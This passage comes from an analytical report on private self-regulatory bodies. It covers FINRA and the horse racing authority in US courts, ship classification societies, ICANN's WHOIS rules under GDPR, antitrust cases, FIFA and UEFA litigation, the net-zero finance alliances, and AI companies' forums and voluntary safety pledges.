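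The 2–1 ruling was preliminary, and Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) notes that it did not settle Alpine's main arguments. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped the whole proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. The order protects only Alpine, but any firm facing immediate expulsion can now make the same argument.

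Slow appeals weaken the threat of expulsion. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that opposes FINRA's powers, reports that Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, waited four years for the SEC to decide his first appeal against penalties of more than $70,000 (NCLA 2026). If an expelled firm could keep trading for four years after each decision, the highest cost of compliance that it would accept in the earlier example would fall from 64 to about 42, so it would only just comply with a rule that costs 40. The SEC could avoid this by deciding such appeals quickly, and an expelled firm may lose customers anyway while it waits.

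Fines face a separate challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks financial penalties for fraud. Eric Smith, whom FINRA had penalised, argued that the same protection applied to him. A panel of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Ohio, Michigan and Tennessee, ruled that it could not help him because he had not raised the point with the SEC first. NCLA, which represents him, says most of the panel's judges thought his right to a jury had probably been violated. The court refused a rehearing in July (Bantz 2026, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*).

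By late 2026 no court had abolished FINRA's disciplinary system, but challenges continued. Black's case was before the Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina. In October a broker asked the Supreme Court to rule on FINRA's power to impose fines in-house. He says that taking a constitutional argument to the SEC first would have been futile (Corso 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

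### Horse racing and the divided courts

Congress used a similar design for horse racing in 2020, after a series of horse deaths and a large doping prosecution. Each state commission had written its own rules. The new Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit, writes national rules on drugs and track safety, and investigates and punishes trainers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves its rules and reviews its penalties.

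Horse owners' groups and several states challenged the law in court. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against it in 2022 because the FTC could not overrule the authority on policy. Within weeks, Congress amended the law to let the FTC change any rule. The change persuaded the Sixth Circuit to uphold the law in 2023, and the Eighth Circuit, which covers Arkansas and Iowa among other states, agreed in 2024. After the amendment, the Fifth Circuit accepted how the authority made rules but still objected to how it enforced them.

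The courts disagree about when supervision has to happen. The racing authority's private employees can decide whom to investigate, demand documents, search a stable and bring charges, and the FTC normally becomes involved only when somebody appeals. The Fifth Circuit regards this as private exercise of government power, since the investigation has already done its harm before the FTC gets involved. The Sixth Circuit reasoned in 2023 that the authority remained subordinate to the FTC because the FTC could rewrite the enforcement rules at any time. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, written in support of the challengers, argues that the authority's rules bind people until the FTC actually uses that power. The SEC has stronger tools over FINRA, the brokers' regulator, including the power to relieve it of enforcement duties,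 so a ruling against the racing authority would not automatically extend to FINRA.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider their rulings in light of its recent decision on a telephone subsidy fund, which had allowed a private company to calculate charges because a federal agency kept the final say. The Sixth and Fifth Circuits both returned to their earlier positions. The Sixth upheld the racing law on 17 December 2025, and the Fifth struck down the authority's enforcement powers again on 11 June 2026. Foretek (2026), in *5th Circ. Says FTC Can't Outsource Horse-Racing Enforcement*, reports that the Fifth thought the telephone case did not affect its reasoning. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, written while the Eighth Circuit was still considering the case, expected the dispute to return to the Supreme Court.

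State governments have also taken sides. In *Attorney General Liz Murrill applauds court victory for Louisiana horsemen*, Louisiana's attorney general called the law "federal overreach". *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions* (Minsky, 2026) reports a new challenge from a trainer who sued in Florida in October, arguing that he should have had a jury and that a private regulator had no right to punish him.

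The Supreme Court could settle the question nationally, but until it does, the authority's power depends on where a horse runs. Texas has refused to accept the authority, so its tracks cannot send their races to bettors in other states, which is a valuable part of the business. Louisiana's tracks keep this main benefit of belonging without having to follow the authority's rules, because a court order stops it from enforcing them there. Tracks in Kentucky must follow the rules to reach the same bettors.

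## Private regulators working across borders, 1968 to 2026

The Supreme Court could settle the racing authority's position with one ruling, because it has jurisdiction over every American racetrack. No single court has jurisdiction over all of shipping, internet names, football or banking. The private bodies in these fields have members in dozens of countries, and when two governments disagree about a rule, the body must satisfy both or risk losing members in one of those countries.

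### Ship inspectors

A classification society is a private organisation that writes technical rules for ships, inspects vessels and certifies those that pass. Classification began in 1760 in a London coffee house, where insurers started a register of which ships were sound. Marine Link's *Russia Dropped from Ship Certification Body as Sanctions Bite* (2022) calls the certificates essential for getting insurance and entering ports. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, so a strict society can lose customers to a lax one.

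Governments also rely on classification societies. Treaties make the country whose flag a ship flies responsible for the ship's safety, but few flag states employ enough inspectors, so most authorise the societies to survey ships and issue official certificates on their behalf. Each society therefore holds separate recognition from many governments, and each government can withdraw its own recognition.

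Seven large societies founded the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in Hamburg in 1968. It sets minimum technical requirements that every member writes into its own rules. To stop owners from escaping repairs by changing societies, the members also agreed that a society taking over a ship would get the ship's record from the previous society and make the owner complete overdue work. The associations Ogus describes honour one another's expulsions in much the same way.

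In 1998 the tanker *Erika* moved between two members of the International Association of Classification Societies, from the French Bureau Veritas to the Italian RINA. On 12 December 1999 the 24-year-old ship broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. In November 2002 the *Prestige*, a 26-year-old tanker certified by the American Bureau of Shipping, sank off north-west Spain and spilled some 60,000 tonnes. French judges convicted RINA of causing pollution in the *Erika* case, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. That year Spain lost its suit against the American Bureau of Shipping in New York because the appeal court found too little evidence that the society had acted recklessly.

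The European Union had set common standards for the societies in 1994. It tightened them after the *Erika* sinking and again in 2009, when it gave its executive, the European Commission, power to fine societies and withdraw their recognition throughout the Union. These penalties covered only the societies' work in Europe. *Commission Decision 2009/491/EC* (2009) sets out criteria for deciding when a society's work for a flag state has become an "unacceptable threat to safety and the environment". According to the European Parliament, eleven societies held EU recognition in May 2015.

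While the European Commission's transport officials wanted stricter inspectors, its competition officials were investigating whether IACS shut out rivals. The Commission's *Antitrust* (2009) describes their concern that IACS might have stopped other societies from joining or sharing in its technical work. Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS' pledges on ship classification* (2009) reports that IACS had always maintained that its members cooperated for safety. To end the case, IACS offered to adopt quality-based membership criteria with guidance on applying them. It would also admit non-members to its working groups and open its technical resolutions and the papers behind them, according to European Sources Online.

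IACS's offer, set out in *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*, specified that it was not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission made the offer legally binding in October 2009, and the Indian, Croatian and Polish registers joined IACS over the next two years. Under the settlement, IACS could still set a high standard as long as outsiders could see the standard and try to meet it.

On 11 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, IACS expelled the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, a member for about fifty years. Its statement, reproduced in Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register's membership of IACS* (2022), referred to outside legal advice and to sanctions in Britain, where the association has its legal home. At least three-quarters of the members had to agree. But Lloyd's List reported that the sanctions did not prevent the register from remaining a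 member, and that the council had also considered the political and reputational damage of keeping it. The register's *International Association of Classification Societies has taken an illegitimate decision* (2022) called the expulsion contrary to the association's charter. The register was preparing an appeal, according to ENGINE's *International classification council revokes Russian membership* (2022).

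Expulsion was damaging to the register because the eleven remaining members covered more than 90 per cent of world shipping, according to an estimate in the Lieber Institute's *War Sanctions Steadily Degrade the Russian Maritime Sector*. The EU withdrew its recognition of the register in July 2022 and closed its ports to ships the register had certified from April 2023.

Russian shipping still had alternatives. Moscow continued to recognise its own register, and India had not joined the sanctions. By June 2022 the Indian Register, still a member of IACS, had certified more than eighty ships managed by a Dubai subsidiary of Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company. The Turkish society Türk Loydu joined IACS in 2023, and the Russian register had not returned by 2026. The association kept its technical rules after the split, but Russia, one of the large shipping nations, no longer had a say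 in them.

### Internet names and European privacy law

ICANN began coordinating internet domain names in 1998 with the backing of the American government, which kept a contract with it until 2016. Since then no government has had a veto over its decisions. ICANN consults governments through an advisory committee, but its authority over businesses comes from its contracts with registries, which each run an ending such as .com, and with registrars, which sell names to the public.

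A registrar that loses its ICANN contract cannot sell domain names under the generic endings, and no rival body can restore that right. Mondaq's *L'ICANN Sévit Contre Les Registrars Défaillants* (2026) reports that in January 2026 ICANN cancelled the contract of 0101 Internet, a Hong Kong registrar that had not paid its fees or adopted a required technical protocol. These contracts largely do not cover country endings such as Germany's .de.

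For years ICANN required registrars to collect and publish contact details for each domain name's owner, administrative contact and technical contact. Anyone could look these up through a service called WHOIS. Police, trademark lawyers and security researchers used it to find out who was behind a website, and spammers used it too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data, applied from 25 May 2018. Companies that broke it risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. European registrars could now be fined if they published the data as ICANN required, and could lose their ICANN contracts if they withheld it.

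ICANN asked European regulators for more time, and they refused. Its board feared that each registrar would find its own way to comply, and ICANN's *Consideration of the Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data* (2018) warned of a "real risk of fragmentation". ICANN's contracts let the board impose temporary rules by a two-thirds vote when these are needed to keep the domain name system stable or secure. The board had to renew each rule every 90 days and could keep it for up to a year. On 17 May 2018 all fifteen directors present approved one. ICANN had never used this power before, according to *ICANN approves messy, unfinished Whois policy* (Murphy, 2018). Registrars, businesses, users and others normally negotiate policies over months or years.

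Under the temporary rule, registrars still had to collect everything but had to hide most personal details from public view. ICANN (2018) explained that people with a legitimate purpose could ask the registrar for the hidden data, and that anyone could reach the domain's owner through a web form or an anonymous email address. The rule was compulsory for data connected with the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). Registrars that found it impractical to separate European customers from others could apply it worldwide.

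EPAG, a German registrar owned by the Canadian company Tucows, thought that even collecting the data was unlawful and said it would stop asking for administrative and technical contacts. On 25 May, ICANN asked a court in Bonn for an emergency order to make it continue. *GDPR and domain names* (Pearson, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) describes the arguments. ICANN argued that it needed all three contacts to deal with crimes and security failures, and compared WHOIS to public trademark registers. EPAG answered that most customers entered the same person three times, so the extra contacts could not be necessary. It added that trademark registers, unlike WHOIS, rested on international treaties.

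The Bonn court sided with EPAG within days, holding that a contract could not oblige a registrar to break the law. Murphy (2018), in *Court denies ICANN's GDPR injunction against Tucows*, notes that ICANN's contracts already required registrars to obey local law, so the contracts partly supported EPAG.

ICANN appealed to a higher court in Cologne, which found no urgent need for the order. According to Out-Law News' *ICANN loses injunction bid in dispute over WHOIS data in Germany* (2018), the judges said that an abstract danger of delay in cases such as fraud could not justify the order. After losing again in September, ICANN (2018) pointed out that the Cologne court had not decided how the GDPR applied to WHOIS. This is fair, since the German courts only refused emergency orders, and a full trial might have ended differently.

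Even so, ICANN's permanent rule adopted most of EPAG's position. Under ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026), in force since August 2025, registrars need not collect an administrative contact, and they may choose whether to offer a technical one. They must hide personal data where the law requires it, and may hide it anywhere else if they have a "commercially reasonable purpose". They may consider where the customer lives but don't have to. As a result, if a private individual in the US owns a website, other Americans usually can't look up who it is, although Congress never passed a law against such lookups.

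As in the earlier example of a foreign fine, no amount of checking could have made registrars comply with the old rule, because most of them could not bear a fine of 4 per cent of turnover. ICANN could have kept the old rule outside Europe, but registrars would have had to sort their customers by country. Instead, it kept a single rule by allowing registrars everywhere to do what the strictest law required.

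Investigators lost the most from the change. In November 2023 ICANN opened a voluntary service that forwards requests for hidden data to registrars. By the end of its two-year trial, the service covered 46 per cent of domain names, and registrars had fully granted only 26 per cent of requests, according to *Domain regulator ICANN tests fast police access to hidden domain owner data* (2026). Tucows left the service in early 2025, and in June users made only 68 requests, the lowest monthly total up to that point (Murphy, 2025). In March 2026 ICANN's board declined to adopt an older plan for a permanent system, and its chair wrote that registrars should be required to take part (Sinha, 2026).

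Governments want ICANN to go further. *Registration Data Issues*, a Governmental Advisory Committee briefing for ICANN's June 2026 meeting, calls for registrars to verify customers' details before a new domain name works. It also calls for a 24-hour deadline for answering urgent police requests, which depends on a reliable way to confirm that the requester is a police officer. ICANN plans to test identity systems run by the FBI and Interpol for this purpose, according to CircleID's *ICANN to Test FBI and INTERPOL Authentication Systems*.

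European law has begun to push registrars towards disclosure. According to the DNS Research Federation, a 2022 cybersecurity directive requires them to keep accurate records and answer justified requests within 72 hours. The directive also requires EU countries to ensure that non-personal registration data is published. Germany's registry has shown the details of companies that own .de names since December 2025. ICANN said in August 2026 that it would keep its own rule, which doesn't require registrars to distinguish companies from people (Domain Brief, *Bei der Unterscheidung juristischer Personen bleibt vorerst alles beim Alten*). A registrar that sells both .de and .com names therefore has to follow two sets of rules for the same customer.

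### How antitrust law threatens private rules

Governments can also use antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, to challenge private rule-making itself. Antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that restrict competition. A self-regulatory body usually rests on an agreement among competitors, so its rules, penalties and membership tests can all be evidence against it.

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Victims can claim three times their losses, and the government can prosecute the worst cases as crimes. EU law bans similar agreements and also forbids dominant organisations from abusing their position, with fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

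In American courts, a good purpose is a weak defence for an industry body that restricts competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers told its members not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an association could not override that decision for its own trade.

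The way a self-regulatory body punishes people can put it at as much risk as the rule it enforces. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and enforced this with inspectors, a tribunal and fines. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, objecting among other things that it had made itself an "extra-governmental agency". The earlier model treats effective discipline as a source of obedience, but here it was part of the case against the guild.

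Competitors can also capture the process of writing a standard. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential American fire-safety code and vote against allowing plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the companies could be liable, even though they had broken none of the association's rules.

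Most safety standards are lawful, because buyers benefit from them and firms remain free to compete. A body lowers its legal risk by publishing its criteria, hearing people before it punishes them and letting independent experts decide. Government supervision lowers that risk more. American courts have given brokers' self-regulators considerable protection where the Securities and Exchange Commission approves and supervises their rules. But one government's approval does not bind another's courts, so a body that is protected at home may still break the law abroad.

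EU judges have been somewhat more open to aims other than competition. In 2002 the EU Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid lawyers to form partnerships with accountants because the rule protected lawyers' independence. In 2023 the court ruled that this exception does not cover rules whose object is to restrict competition. Even when a body would probably win in court, a member may leave to avoid years of litigation. AI companies have the same worry when they discuss cooperating on safety.

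### Football

FIFA, which governs world football, and UEFA, which governs the European game, are private associations under Swiss law, which gives associations wide freedom to manage their own affairs. Clubs belong to national associations, which belong to FIFA and UEFA, so a club that breaks away risks being barred from its domestic league and the Champions League, and its players risk being barred from the World Cup. National governments have mostly accepted one federation per country.

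The federations also decide where a club can complain. Their rules send disputes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne. The Swiss Federal Tribunal can set aside CAS decisions only on narrow grounds. Switzerland is not in the EU, and the Swiss court does not treat EU competition law as part of Swiss public policy. A Belgian club that thought a FIFA rule broke EU law therefore had to argue this before private arbitrators and then before that court.

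In April 2021, twelve leading clubs from England, Spain and Italy announced a European Super League to compete with the Champions League. FIFA and UEFA had already threatened to ban participants. Fans protested, the British government threatened legislation, and all six English clubs withdrew within three days. The company behind the league sued in Madrid, and the judge there referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

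The EU Court of Justice ruled on 21 December 2023 that FIFA and UEFA had abused their dominant position because they could forbid a competing tournament, and punish clubs and players who joined it, without published criteria or a fair procedure. They also ran tournaments themselves, so they were judging applications from their own competitors. The Court accepted that football has a legitimate interest in common rules and in competitions that teams enter on merit. A federation can therefore still require prior approval, and refuse a rival league, if its criteria are clear, objective and proportionate. The Court did not rule on the new approval rules UEFA had published in 2022.

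The French midfielder Lassana Diarra challenged FIFA's power over players who leave a club. Lokomotiv Moscow ended his contract in 2014, and FIFA ordered him to pay the club €10.5 million for breaking it. Under FIFA's rules, his next club would share the debt. FIFA would also presume that the new club had encouraged the breach and could stop it from signing players. The Belgian club Charleroi offered him a job only on condition that it would not be liable. He could not get that assurance and went a season without playing.

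On 4 October 2024 the Court held that these rules violated both workers' freedom to move within the EU and competition law. It accepted that clubs need fairly stable squads, but compared the rules to an agreement among employers not to hire each other's staff. FIFA could have changed its rules for transfers within the EU only, but, like ICANN, it found it easier to change them for everyone. In December 2024 it issued interim rules for all its national associations, under which a player's new club shares the debt only if there is evidence that it induced the breach.

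The Royal Football Club Seraing case raised the question of whether Belgian judges had to treat a CAS decision as final. The Belgian club had sold an investment company part of its players' future transfer value, which FIFA prohibits. FIFA banned the club from signing players, and CAS partly upheld the punishment (Sportlegis, 2025). The Swiss court refused to set the CAS decision aside. Seraing was meanwhile suing in Belgium.

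On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice held that a decision by the Court of Arbitration for Sport cannot be final if the dispute concerns sport as a business within the EU and no member state court has checked the decision against EU public policy, the Union's most basic legal rules, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration*. National courts must be able to make this check thoroughly, even if neither side asks them to. Agence Europe's *National courts have power to review decisions of arbitral tribunals* reports that a central part of the reasoning was that athletes and clubs generally do not choose arbitration freely, because the federations impose it.

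The ruling allowed compulsory arbitration to continue. White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling* emphasises the Court's view that such arbitration may be legitimate because sport needs uniform decisions. Bellis and Ross (2025), in *The EU Court of Justice holds that awards rendered by the Court*, welcome this part of the judgment. Wolters Kluwer's commentary raises the concern that courts will now interfere with arbitration more widely. The effect on football could be large, because judges in 27 countries may reach different conclusions about the same FIFA decision, and only some of these cases will go back to the Court of Justice. UEFA has begun to offer Dublin as an alternative legal seat for some arbitrations, which puts the resulting decisions under an EU court from the start.

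FIFA and UEFA still run the competitions that clubs and players want to enter, and they have lost little of this power. The Super League's company won at the EU's court in Luxembourg in 2023 and again in Madrid, where an appeal court ruled against UEFA in October 2025, but none of the clubs that had withdrawn came back. Barcelona left the project in February 2026, and days later Real Madrid and UEFA announced an agreement in principle to end their legal dispute. Britain, which is outside the EU, has given FIFA and UEFA's position new legal support. Its Football Governance Act of 2025 created a regulator that can forbid English clubs to join breakaway competitions. Clubs probably stayed less from fear of expulsion than because staying was valuable and they faced pressure from fans and governments that the EU's judges could not remove.

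### The net-zero alliances

In 2020 and 2021, banks, insurers and asset managers formed alliances to help cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2050, so that people would release no more than they remove from the air. Members promised to set targets for the emissions of the companies they lent to, insured or invested in. The United Nations Environment Programme's finance arm convened the alliances of banks and insurers. International backing gave the alliances moral standing, but no government gave their rules legal effect.

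The insurers' alliance failed first. It started in July 2021 with eight members and had about thirty by early 2023. The German reinsurer Munich Re left at the end of March 2023, citing antitrust risks. On 15 May the attorneys general of 23 American states wrote to members, suggesting that their cooperation might break antitrust law and demanding documents. Several of Europe's largest insurers, including Allianz, AXA and Swiss Re, left within two weeks. Membership soon fell to about a dozen, and the alliance closed in April 2024.

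The officials argued that competitors had agreed to restrict supply. If insurers jointly stop covering coal mines, mining becomes more expensive, much as if the insurers had agreed to raise prices. Members replied that each set its own targets and decided for itself whom to insure. Both descriptions were partly true, since members of the alliances made the same published promises but set individual targets. No court decided the question for the insurers, because their alliance collapsed before anyone sued it.

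The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative was much larger. BusinessGreen's *Asset managers commit to aligning $16tr of assets with net zero* counted 273 signatories managing $61 trillion at an early stage, and there were more than 325 by the end of 2024. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued three of the largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings in coal companies to reduce coal production. The states cited climate alliances as evidence. In January 2025 BlackRock left the initiative, saying that membership had caused confusion and prompted legal inquiries. A few days later the initiative suspended its work and took down its list of signatories, as Ropes & Gray's *NZAM updates signatory requirements* describes. In August a federal judge let most of the states' case proceed.

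The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks. At its peak it had nearly 150, which held more than 40 per cent of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). The six largest American banks all left between early December 2024 and early January 2025. Canadian banks followed, then Japanese ones, then HSBC, Barclays and UBS in the summer. Most of the smaller members remained in August, when the alliance paused its work and asked members to vote on replacing membership with general guidance, which UNEP FI (2025) recommended as the best way to keep supporting banks. On 3 October 2025 the members voted to close the alliance.

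Accounts differ on why the banks left. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) says they began leaving because they feared antitrust suits. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) links the departures to the election of Donald Trump, who had promised more oil and gas drilling. *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*, by the Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group, argues that banks were never very committed and kept financing new fossil fuel projects throughout.

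The insurers' departures are the best evidence for the antitrust explanation. They came eighteen months before the election, many of the insurers were European, and Munich Re gave antitrust as its reason. But a company leaving for other reasons may cite legal risk because it is a convenient explanation, and some members may have wanted to keep insuring fossil fuel projects.

The evidence is weaker for American banks. In October 2022 nineteen attorneys general began investigating six of them over the banks' alliance, but all six stayed for another two years. They left within about two months of the 2024 presidential election. The Texas suit against the asset managers was also filed in those weeks, so the timing doesn't show whether the banks feared courts or politicians more. In April 2025 the alliance stopped requiring members to aim to limit global warming to 1.5°C, but HSBC, Barclays and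 UBS left anyway.

Membership was also worth little by then. A bank could leave and keep its own climate targets without losing its licence or customers' deposits. The Sierra Club reports that five of the six big American banks kept internal targets after leaving, while Wells Fargo dropped its goals. In the terms of the earlier model, a bank could earn almost as much outside the alliance as inside it. If a bank thought membership brought a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a $500 million legal bill, the expected cost would be $5 million a year, probably more than membership was worth. Even a weak or legally mistaken antitrust threat could therefore drive the members out of an alliance like this.

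Leaving the asset managers' alliance hurt firms only where their customers cared. In 2025 the large Dutch pension fund PFZW withdrew about €14 billion from BlackRock, partly because it wanted managers who put more weight on sustainability. European clients like PFZW help explain why the alliance survived. It dropped its demand that members commit to net zero by 2050, and Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) quotes its explanation that the change reflected "jurisdictional realities". It reopened on 25 February 2026 with more than 250 signatories and seven promised actions instead of ten. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (2026) stresses that signatories set their targets independently, which is also the natural defence against an antitrust claim.

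Members from Britain, continental Europe and Australasia now dominate the alliance, and the largest American managers have stayed out, according to Net Zero Investor's *Doubling down*. Two other American firms, T. Rowe Price and Wellington Management, signed only through their European and British companies, according to Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026).

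## AI companies' forums and voluntary pledges, 2016 to 2026

AI companies began making joint promises about responsible behaviour in 2016. As with the net-zero alliances, governments have mostly encouraged the companies' groups and pledges without making them legally binding, and a company could usually leave with few consequences.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The non-profit brings companies together with universities and campaign groups, and its founders promised these outside groups as many board seats as the companies. It publishes guidance on topics such as labelling AI-generated images and releasing large models safely. Members accept some general principles, but the Partnership has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone.

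The Chinese search company Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in October 2018 and let its membership lapse in 2020. Press reports attributed this to the membership fee and financial pressure, while Baidu said it was still discussing renewal. The US government had by then begun to restrict trade with some Chinese AI firms, so politics may also have played a part. Whatever the reason, Baidu lost nothing it needed to do business in China, so in the earlier model its outside option was worth almost as much as membership.

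The campaign group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 for a different reason. In more than a year as a member, it had not seen the Partnership change how companies behaved or get them to consult campaigners more systematically. The companies stayed, since membership required little of them, but a body that claims to speak with outsiders needs some of them to trust it.

### Promises to the White House

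In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to make eight promises. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the companies promised to red-team their models before release, which means attacking them in search of dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a model. The remaining promises were to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can do, research AI's harm to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

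The July version of the promises covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, so read literally it exempted any company that was slightly behind. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The promises were to last until laws covered the same issues.

The White House set up no way of checking whether the companies kept their promises. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the promises. In principle the Federal Trade Commission can act against a business that deceives its customers, and a broken public promise may count as deception. But a promise to "empower" a safety team is so vague that it is hard to prove a company broke it.

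### The Frontier Model Forum

A few days after the first White House signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Only companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can join, whereas the Partnership also admits campaigners. The Forum describes its work as identifying good practice, supporting research, and passing information between companies and governments.

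According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the Forum requires members to publicly acknowledge the risks of AI, review safety throughout a model's life, be able to delay or suspend its release, and commit money and staff time for at least three years. There is no public record of the Forum punishing a member for failing to meet these conditions.

By March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had published briefs on how to set danger thresholds for AI models and how to report tests of their biological capabilities. That month all its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats, and worrying new capabilities. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining what it would cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards)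 and the poisoning of training data as examples of weaknesses.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety procedures and information about security flaws, under legal arrangements meant to prevent antitrust violations. The Forum used some of this material to write guidance on requests whose answers could help either a biologist or a bioterrorist. Outsiders cannot check the Forum's account because the exchanges are confidential.

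In April 2026, the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the same channel to detect Chinese competitors that trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies argued that copied models could lack safeguards, but they also had a commercial interest. One person familiar with American officials' estimates put the cost at billions of dollars in lost profit a year.

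This gives members a reason to stay that the Partnership on AI lacked, because a company that left the Forum would lose warnings that protect its income. It also complicates the Forum's position under antitrust law. Antitrust authorities would probably have little objection to rivals sharing information about attackers, but if the members agreed on which customers to refuse, they would look more like the American dress designers who boycotted shops selling copies.

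### Seoul and the Chinese alliance

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. Four more joined later. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China, where Zhipu AI was the first to sign. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a model's risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

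This promise was much more demanding than those of 2023, although each company chose its own threshold and nobody was responsible for deciding whether a company had crossed it.

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China organised a separate set of safety commitments. Government ministries had helped create the alliance in 2017, and a research institute under the industry ministry runs its secretariat. Seventeen companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. They did not promise to name a level of risk at which they would stop. The alliance revised the text in 2025 to put more weight on frontier risks and international cooperation.

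The alliance has no penalties of its own that would worry a company like Tencent. But its members made their promises to an organisation close to the officials who regulate them, and those officials can put pressure on companies in other ways. So a Chinese signatory may take a promise more seriously than its wording requires, though this is hard to test from outside.

### How well companies kept their promises

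Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently answered all 30 for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest by discussion with colleagues.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed most recently, came last with 13.

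Companies scored best on promises that were easy to keep or did not apply to them. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helped to advertise the models. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half the companies made no models that generate them and received the points anyway. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored nothing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with its AI Safety Institute. These results are roughly what we would expect from the earlier condition for obedience when nobody can be expelled.

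The researchers scored silence as failure, although the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight headings and may have good reasons not to describe how they guard their weights. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that undermined the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms hides child abuse material from investigators. The study therefore measures disclosure better than conduct, and it cannot show what companies would have done without the pledge.

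The six members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked highest, averaging about 74 per cent against about 40 for the rest. Membership may have helped, since the Forum has published reports partly meant to help companies meet such promises, but its members are also the richest developers of frontier models, with the most staff to write safety documents. Researchers who studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, also had difficulty separating the effect of membership from the kind of firm that joins.

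At least twelve companies had a frontier AI safety framework by November 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). Twenty had promised under the Seoul commitments to publish one by February 2025, so some were apparently many months late. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft on time, but missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version and released it in August.

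Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve of the frameworks in late 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would have reached only 52 per cent. The criteria are stricter than anything the companies had promised, so low scores are not evidence of broken promises, but they do show how much freedom the Seoul text left its signatories. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave none of the seven companies it graded more than a D for planning how to keep very advanced AI under control.

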